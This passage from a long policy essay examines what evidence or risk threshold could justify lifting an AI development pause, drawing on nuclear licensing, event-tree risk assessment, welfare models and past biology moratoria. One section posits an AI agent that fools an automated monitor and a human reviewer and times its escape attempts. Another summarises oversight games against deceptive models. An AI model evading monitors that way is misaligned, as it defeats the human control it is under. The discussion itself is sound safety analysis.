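The goals also leave out some harms. The NRC's staff pointed out in 1997 that no goal covered land contamination, although the Chernobyl accident had shown how badly it could damage a society. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the commissioners again declined to treat economic damage as equal in importance to harm to health. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, but radiation killed nobody in the first weeks, so an accident like that would barely count against the goal for prompt deaths.

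Operating experience is too limited to confirm that reactors meet the targets. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. American reactors had accumulated almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025 (Balch, *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations*, 2026), and that record includes the Three Mile Island accident. If every reactor had just met the target, the chance of at least one damaged core in that time would have been about 33%. One accident is therefore consistent with the target, but also with a rate several times higher. Confirming the target for a large early release would take 300,000 reactor-years without one, so the regulator has to rely on calculation instead.

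### Multiplying the safeguards

The calculation is called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the faults that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out what happens if each safeguard works or fails. They draw the possibilities as a branching diagram called an event tree and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It needs electricity to cool its core even after it shuts down, so it has two diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 2,500. A steam-driven pump can then cool the core until the grid returns, but it fails 1 time in 20. If the core melts, the containment building around it fails to hold the radioactive material 1 time in 10. (All these numbers are invented.)

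| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 1/20 × 2,499/2,500 | About 1 in 20 |
| Both generators fail, the pump works | 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 19/20 | About 1 in 53,000 |
| Generators and pump fail, the building holds | 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/20 × 9/10 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Generators, pump and building all fail | 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/20 × 1/10 | 1 in 10 million |

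The core melts on the last two branches, which have a combined chance of one in a million per year. The owner reached this figure with equipment that fails as often as 1 time in 20, and without needing a million years of observation. A full assessment adds up the results of many such trees, and the total is compared with the target of 1 in 10,000 per year.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated given the failures that came before it. Suppose one grid failure in 1,000 comes from a storm that also floods the generators and the pump. This adds 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000 per year, to the frequency of a melted core. The added risk is 50 times the total from the table. Putting more generators in the same basement would not reduce it, because the storm would flood them too.

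This is roughly what happened at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the owner had planned for flooded most of the generators, the switchgear and many of the batteries, and three cores melted. The owner's engineers had calculated in 2008 that waves of that size were possible, but the company had not acted on the result.

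People can also be the shared cause. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose water. The emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the flow from the pumps.

Engineers add shared causes to their trees, but they first have to think of them and then estimate how often they occur. The NRC's advisory committee recognised this difficulty in 1980. It proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 for a melted core, and a separate limit on large releases if the core did melt. It did so because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower melting rate with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. In 1987 it wrote of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk.

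The results can also change a great deal when analysts redo the calculations. In a 2000 critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, then revised that to only twice as likely. The NRC's advisers nonetheless thought that regulators would make more balanced decisions with such assessments than without them. An assessment can get the total risk wrong and still reveal a specific weakness, such as two generators that depend on one fuel tank.

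### Proof before building or before operating?

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a new type of reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers as "at best noncommittal" about it. The commission still issued a construction permit that August, on condition that the company show the final design to be safe before operating the reactor.

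Three labour unions objected that the reactor was "inherently unsafe" under existing technology, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960). The court ruled that the AEC needed as firm a finding of safety before construction as before operation.

In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. It held that, to issue a construction permit, the AEC needed only enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site. The AEC could make the definitive safety finding later, because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction.

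The unions feared that once the company had spent heavily on the reactor, the AEC would not dare to refuse an operating licence. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the Act. The majority replied that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment and that the company was building at its own risk. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought that so much spending would create momentum in the applicant's favour.

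The AEC did grant the licence. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the reactor's power but were still well below its maximum, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. The designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure. Nobody was hurt and very little radiation escaped. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

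The accident gives some support to both sides. The experts had approved a reactor with a fault they had not found, as the unions feared they might. But the fault appeared at low power, inside a strong building, and the public was not harmed. The AEC also probably would not have found the fault on paper, however long it had delayed construction.

Builders disliked the two-step system too, because they could finish a plant and still have no permission to run it. Since 1989 the NRC has offered a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction. The owner has to prove more at the start but is less likely to end up with a plant it can't run.

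For AI, the answer depends on which stage counts as building. A reactor without fuel can't melt down, whatever its design, but a partly trained model can already take actions during tests, and someone could steal a copy. Starting a large training run is therefore more like loading fuel than building the reactor, which corresponds to building the data centre. On this comparison, PauseAI wants proof at about the stage where nuclear law requires an operating licence. S. 4214 would intervene earlier than the AEC did with the Fermi reactor, because it would stop companies from building data centres.

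### Did licensing become a ban?

The White House thinks that American reactor licensing came close to one. According to its May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that have since been completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The White House blames the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, goes further and describes the NRC as working "almost entirely to prevent or delay" new reactors.

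Much of the gap began because utilities wanted fewer reactors. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, while high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about 30 years. Orders had mostly stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Some states also added obstacles. California, for example, halted new reactors in 1976 until there was a way to dispose of their waste.

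The next round of applications is stronger evidence against the idea of a ban. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites. Owners finished two, at Vogtle in Georgia, about seven years late and for more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of another two, in South Carolina, abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Nobody began building the other ten, because cheap natural gas had made them unattractive.

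Cost and regulation are hard to separate, though. Safety rules affect how much steel, paperwork and inspection a plant needs, and after Three Mile Island the NRC required changes to half-built plants. Owners had to redo work while paying interest on their loans. The 2025 order requires the NRC to set a strict threshold for demanding design changes once construction has begun, which would address this problem directly. The NRC estimates that its proposed overhaul of the licensing rules could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That is about a twentieth of what Vogtle cost, although the overhaul covers only part of what regulation costs.

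The Mackinac Center also points out that France, Canada, South Korea and China kept building reactors. Those countries have nuclear regulators too, which suggests that requiring safety before operation doesn't by itself stop construction. The comparison doesn't show whether the American problem came from licensing, finance or building a different design each time.

### The same test, applied faster

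Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directs it to regulate in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The 2025 order sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directs the NRC to cut staff and reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency has proposed to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the dose limits unchanged. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026), a rule from October 2026 lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors.

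In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its safety advisory committee to focus on novel designs and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. But in 1961 the Supreme Court listed a full investigation by this committee among the safeguards that would protect the public from a hasty licence. A safeguard can therefore be weakened after it has helped persuade people to accept a decision.

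The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. It finished its review of TerraPower's plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The Clinch River review in Tennessee took 14 months, according to the NRC (2026), and the Long Mott review in Texas took 18. All three projects still need operating licences.

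TerraPower has started building, but the chemical company Dow has not decided whether to use its permit for Long Mott. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) quotes a Dow executive who says the decision will depend on "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability", so the cost of the plant remains an obstacle even though the permit came quickly.

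Congress kept the words "adequate protection" while the government, applying that test, authorised more than a hundred reactors in 24 years, then few for decades, and then six in a single year (four of them at Long Mott). The condition for lifting an AI pause could be applied just as variably, and developers could not tell from its wording alone how long they would have to wait.

### Would nuclear methods work for AI?

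PauseAI wants an agency with the power to approve or refuse each training run, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and it publishes safety standards, but national regulators license reactors. PauseAI's agency would therefore be more like an international version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

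Several researchers want to apply the NRC's methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and write down their assumptions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws on nuclear licensing to recommend that developers present structured safety arguments, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers numerical limits like the NRC's goals.

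Carpenter and Ezell's objection to an FDA for AI is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, and it applies at least as strongly to these proposals. An event tree needs a probability for every branch. Reactor engineers get many of theirs from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, and they can use well-tested physics to calculate how a core heats up. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a larger model will do, and they replace their models within months. The assessment could still help them find gaps in their safeguards, as it does at a nuclear plant, but a total probability such as one in a million would mean very little.

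The ways an AI system could fail are also harder to list. Engineers who understood the physics of the Fermi reactor still missed a loose plate, and an AI system, unlike a plate, might look for the weakest point in its safeguards. Suppose a developer relies on a sealed test environment, an automated monitor and a human reviewer, each of which fails to stop 1 escape attempt in 100. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in one attempt in a million. But an agent that can tell when the monitor would miss something might also know what would fool the reviewer, and might wait until both were likely to fail. The agent would then be the shared cause of the failures, as the tsunami was at Fukushima. The closest nuclear equivalent is sabotage, one of the risks that made the NRC's advisers doubt very low estimates.

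Reactor accidents also happen at a known location, so the NRC can define its goals for people within 1 mile and 10 miles of a plant and require plans to evacuate them. The designers of Long Mott expect its emergency zone to extend only 400 metres, because a coating on each fuel particle holds in radioactive material even at very high temperatures. An AI system that copied itself to other computers would have no such zone, so a limit of 0.1% of other risks would have to apply to everybody.

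The AEC's position in 1956 was closer to that of AI regulators today. It couldn't calculate the probability of an accident, so it told Congress that safety would depend on recognising possible accidents, making them unlikely, and protecting the public through containment and isolation if one happened. A regulator could similarly require developers to train and test an experimental AI system on computers with no outside connection. But a reactor could supply electricity from behind two inches of steel, while most of an AI agent's commercial value comes from connecting it to the outside world.

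## How much remaining risk would justify ending a pause?

Tests, safety cases and event trees all leave some chance of disaster, so anyone who would end a pause based on them has to accept some risk. The wording of the proposals doesn't settle how much. Two scientists could both call a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at one in a billion, which is 10 million times lower.

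The condition for lifting a pause could be a risk threshold, a stated probability of harm above which developers may not proceed. It could instead be a comparison, with the pause ending when another year of it would do more harm than good. Finke suggests a similar comparison, in which experts estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement.

### Limits borrowed from other industries

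Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In *AI* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, he argued that nobody can prove a system "safe" because the word is too general. He said developers should instead show with high confidence that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

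In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell bases his limit for extinction risk on nuclear power. He takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a meltdown, and says the acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The article also reports that people who run AI companies put the chance of catastrophe much higher: Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Dividing 10% by his limits gives 10 million to 100 million, so his ratio is correct only if the 10% is spread over about a century.

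Russell's starting point is also debatable. American regulators aim for less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, which is 1,000 times looser than his figure. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives the accepted meltdown risk as one in a million. Applied to the American target, Russell's reasoning would allow an extinction risk of one in 100,000 to one in a million a year. His step from a meltdown to extinction is just as hard to justify, because he tightens the limit only 10 to 100 times, although extinction would kill eight billion people and the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Fukushima killed few or none through radiation.

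Some regulators tighten their risk limits faster than the possible death toll grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a Dutch nuclear rule under which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion. The rule wasn't designed for extinction, but for eight billion deaths it would set a limit below 1 in 10²², and no evidence could show that a risk was that low.

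Leonie Koessler and her two co-authors do not propose a specific risk threshold for AI. They found that regulators in other industries have set thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept, copying another industry or, more rarely, weighing costs against benefits. They think AI may need a cost-benefit approach because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They would also apply the threshold indirectly, with a regulator working out which capabilities could push the risk above it, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and developers testing for those capabilities. Koessler and her co-authors prefer this because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and because companies would be tempted to produce low risk estimates under a strict numerical rule.

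Most risk thresholds since then have been based on what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could choose to define them by a model's capabilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers define risk tiers by capability. A company can follow either the Seoul commitments or the EU code without saying what probability of catastrophe it accepts.

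### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate, before they build superintelligence, the probability that it would escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test in July 1945, some of the project's physicists had asked whether the explosion could set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere.

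They answered by comparing two flows of energy. Fusion would heat the air, but hot air also loses energy as radiation, and if the loss exceeds the heating at every temperature, the reaction dies out. A report finished in 1946, after the test, and quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the loss is always greater. Its writers deliberately used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire.

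This calculation gives a margin of safety, not a probability. The famous probability comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Inside Science, he would have refused to go ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, and Engels and colleagues give it as three in 100,000, about 90 times Horgan's figure. Even the lowest of these is more than 30 times as high as Russell's limits.

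Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, for example by finding a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program. They estimated that against a much more capable opponent, rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, the overseer would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%.

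The games are a weak basis for such a number. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the "escape" in one game was role-play that another model judged. In the debate game, a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The 1945 physicists, like reactor engineers, had well-tested physics to work from.

A more useful idea in the paper is the control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. Suppose an agency approves one system every six months, each with an independent 1% risk of causing a permanent loss of control. The half-life is then just under 35 years, or 69 systems. To hold the total risk over a century to 1%, the agency would have to keep the risk from each of the 200 systems below about 1 in 20,000. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to specify whether it covers one system, one year or everything the agency will ever approve.

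### When does waiting stop paying?

The remaining risk has to be compared with the harm of waiting. People may die during a pause whom the new technology would have saved, as can happen when a drug is delayed. A simple model shows how these deaths affect the level of risk that would justify ending the pause. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that research lowers this risk continuously, at a rate of 10% of its current value per year. About 0.75% of the people alive die each year. Suppose also, very optimistically, that safe AI would end those deaths.

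After t years of waiting, the expected loss, as a share of the population, is

L(t) = 0.0075t + 0.2e^(−0.1t).

The first term counts the ordinary deaths during the wait, and the second is the risk that remains. Another year is worth waiting as long as it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. The two are equal when

0.1 × risk = 0.0075,

which gives a risk of 7.5%. The risk reaches that level after 10 × ln(0.2/0.075), or about 10 years.

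Many people think extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. If catastrophe counts 100 times as heavily, the condition becomes 100 × 0.1 × risk = 0.0075. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to 0.075%, which takes 10 × ln(0.2/0.00075), or about 56 years.

| Years of waiting | Ordinary deaths | Remaining risk | Expected loss | Expected loss if catastrophe counts 100 times |
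|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 2,000% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 12% | 16% | 1,217% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 7.4% | 15% | 743% |
| 20 | 15% | 2.7% | 18% | 286% |
| 30 | 23% | 1.0% | 23% | 122% |
| 56 | 42% | 0.07% | 42% | 49% |
| 80 | 60% | 0.007% | 60% | 61% |

(All figures are percentages of the present population.)

The starting risk affects only how long to wait, while the speed of research also affects the level of risk at which to end the pause. If the risk fell by 20% a year, waiting would be worthwhile for about eight years, until the risk was 3.75%. If it fell by 5% a year, waiting would be worthwhile for less than six years, and the remaining risk would be 15%. If research cut the risk by less than 3.75% a year, waiting would never be worthwhile in the unweighted model. Slow progress can therefore be a reason for a shorter pause, which most supporters of a pause would find hard to accept.

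Suppose research stalls after five years, with the risk of catastrophe at 12%. More people die with each further year of waiting and the risk doesn't fall, so the only choices left are to launch at 12% or never launch. If only people alive today count, launching is better, because without it they all eventually die. If a catastrophe counts as 100 times the loss of the present population, launching has an expected loss of 12 times that population, while never launching loses it once. Launching is then better only if the risk is below 1%.

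### What published models add

A weight of 100 is small by the standards of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which considers a form of utilitarianism in which every future life counts as much as a present one. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even 1% of the time available for future life is more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of that length.

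Waiting can also endanger future generations, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation during the pause. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a few percent of AI risk could easily be rational. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and safe AI would remove them. In the waiting model with a weight of 100 on future generations, the best wait then falls from 56 years to about 29, with a remaining AI risk of about 1.1%. Even an infinite weight would lower that risk only to 1%.

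Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, would raise life expectancy if

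(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% would pass. The result depends heavily on the promised cure for ageing. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Once waiting can make AI safer, Bostrom gets much shorter delays than the simple model does. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months. The main reason is that he turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but by his own figure of 170,000 a day, the true number is about 62 million. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a wait of more than 11 years. (Neither rate is right for a long wait, because people's risk of dying rises as they age.)

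He also considers people who care less about the distant future, or who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. These preferences often lengthen the best delay, though seldom by decades. In a more detailed version, researchers make especially fast progress once they have the finished system to study. He would therefore move quickly towards that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". PauseAI would stop before the training run. Bostrom's timing gives researchers better evidence, but a dangerous system may already exist by then.

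In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that his models don't imply any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his main example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, and that multiple rises as they get richer. They should switch the AI off once the multiple reaches 10, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% growth.

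How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, the multiple is 6 + ln(c), where c is income relative to today. It reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra income loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. In both his model and Bostrom's, much of the case for accepting risk therefore depends on the promise of a cure for ageing.

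Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024) that faster technological progress can make long-term survival more likely. A society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage, and it becomes willing to spend more on safety as it gets richer. If a stage carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 63% over 100 years and 39% over 50. On this view, a pause at a dangerous stage could add to the total risk.

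Their argument is strongest when the danger comes from living with a technology, as with nuclear weapons, and weaker when it comes from taking the next step, as in the waiting model. They also consider speeding up technology in general, and acknowledge that this can add to risk directly. A pause that stopped frontier AI but let safety research continue would not simply be the reverse of that.

### Unmeasured risks and missing consent

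All these models need an estimate of the risk, and informed people disagree widely about it. Engels and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is likely, with the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is negligible. The unweighted waiting model gives no reason to wait if the starting risk is 2%, but a wait of about 25 years if it is 90%, as Tegmark estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that when AI researchers give a 10% chance of doom, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

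Very low thresholds are especially hard to use because the chance that a safety case is wrong can add more risk than the case calculates, as with the software-writing agent. If a case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the looser of Russell's limits. Good physicists have made such mistakes, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

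A threshold could rule out a launch that even the developer thinks has a 10% chance of killing everyone. With a threshold, two people could also tell whether they disagree about the danger or about how much danger is tolerable. But nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to tell 7.5% from 0.75%, let alone confirm a risk of one in 100 million. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

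The people at risk have not agreed to it, and measuring the risk better wouldn't answer that objection. A company that launches superintelligence chooses for everybody, unlike Bostrom's patient, who chooses surgery only for himself. Russell has warned that technology companies are gambling with the future of the human species (Fortune, 2026). Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death from an industrial activity to one in a million a year. In the simple model, ending the pause at a risk of 7.5% minimises expected deaths, but that risk is 75,000 times the regulators' limit.

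A pause also affects people without their consent, including patients who would willingly accept the risk of an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have reason to want a launch sooner than the young and healthy do. No date would suit everyone, so governments would have to decide for other people, as they do when they license a nuclear reactor. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in", but a vote in one country wouldn't establish consent elsewhere. The United States and China, which would initially control the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, have only about a fifth of the world's population.

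## What happened to earlier halts that were meant to last until safety was shown?

Governments, scientists and companies have halted risky work before, on the understanding that it could resume once somebody had dealt with the danger. Two halts in biology ended within about three years, while California's ban on new nuclear reactors has lasted fifty. AI companies have promised since 2023 to stop their own work under similar conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its work.

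### Two halts in biology that ended

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics and those that would splice in genes from animal viruses. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards of recombinant DNA molecules more fully "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

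The second half of that condition was much easier to meet than the first. Nobody could yet say how dangerous the experiments were, but biologists knew how to build containment. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this agreement in June 1976, which still prohibited some experiments.

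For some of the riskier experiments, the guidelines required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year breeding one. A failure rate that low is easy to check in bacteria, although tests of flight software can't confirm it. By the rule of three, a tester needs to find no survivors among about 300 million cells, and one millilitre of dense culture contains more than that.

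The voluntary halt on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months if it ended at Asilomar, or 23 months if it ended with the NIH guidelines. Nobody had shown that recombinant DNA was harmless by either date. Much of the evidence for its safety came later, from experiments that the guidelines allowed. In 1979, for example, after the NIH had begun to relax its rules, NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

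Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar were judging their own work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, shared that concern and in July 1976 imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

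The second halt concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading between mammals through the air, to learn what might emerge in nature. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy for the research, and scientists did not have to show that any experiment was safe.

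A contractor wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and an advisory board made recommendations. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for weighing the risks and benefits of each proposed experiment, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months. The NIH had already exempted 10 of the 21 projects affected.

The argument started again after the Covid-19 pandemic. Critics thought the 2017 procedure covered too little, since only a handful of projects ever went through it. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on a much wider range of pathogens until officials wrote a stricter policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. A condition that only requires a policy is easy to meet, but a later government that dislikes the policy can easily restart the halt.

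### Proof that never came

Since 1976, California law has barred the building of new nuclear reactors until the California Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The state legislature can then overrule the finding. In 1978 the commission concluded that no such technology existed, and it has never found otherwise.

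People who want to build reactors in California can do almost nothing to meet this condition, because disposal is a federal responsibility. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for a repository, but the Obama administration abandoned the project around 2010, largely because of opposition in Nevada. In 2026 the United States still had nowhere to dispose of spent fuel permanently. The Diablo Canyon plant, which the law exempted, has kept producing the same kind of waste, and in 2022 the legislature voted to let it run until 2030.

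Officially, California's condition is about cost rather than safety. Utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld it because California had given an economic reason: reactors with no way to dispose of their fuel could become very expensive. Other states had similar laws, but Wisconsin repealed its version in 2016 and Kentucky relaxed its own in 2017, although the waste problem was no nearer a solution.

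Wisconsin also had the law that came closest to a literal "proven safe" condition, a 1998 mining law known as "prove it first". It covered sulphide ores, which can release acid and heavy metals into water once mined. A company that wanted to mine such ore had to name a mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without doing so. These could be two different mines. The state's Department of Natural Resources checked the evidence and could accept it.

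This condition was much clearer than "provably safe". It specified who would decide and over what period, and the law defined pollution by reference to official findings that a mine had broken environmental law. The company behind the proposed Crandon mine offered mines in California, Arizona and northern Canada as examples, but in 2003 two Native American tribes bought the Crandon site and dropped the project. No company ever got a permit for a sulphide mine under the law. Governor Scott Walker signed its repeal in December 2017, and the law stopped applying the following July, after 20 years.

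Wisconsin's test was very hard to pass, and passing it would not have shown much about whether the next mine would stay clean. If only one sulphide mine in 20 stayed clean, a company that searched long enough would still find one, and its own mine would probably pollute. A clean record would have been more informative if companies had been required to report on every comparable mine, including those that polluted.

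### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that form one, so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use it in patients "unless and until" scientists had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, chaired the organising committee.

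The Statement on Superintelligence has almost the same structure, requiring both scientific agreement on safety and public support. Neither text names anyone who could declare the requirements met. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies suggested allowing clinical trials under strict conditions, without first requiring broad consensus. The following year the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

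Researchers can study part of the safety question during the halt, because some countries allow research on embryos that nobody will implant. But they can only learn whether edited people stay healthy and have healthy children by studying edited people. The organisers of the third summit, in 2023, still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies in gene and cell therapy called for a further ten-year moratorium, while several start-ups were raising money to develop the technology. The halt has now lasted 11 years. It relies mostly on national laws, and in the United States on a clause in the annual budget that stops the FDA from considering applications.

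### Germany's three months

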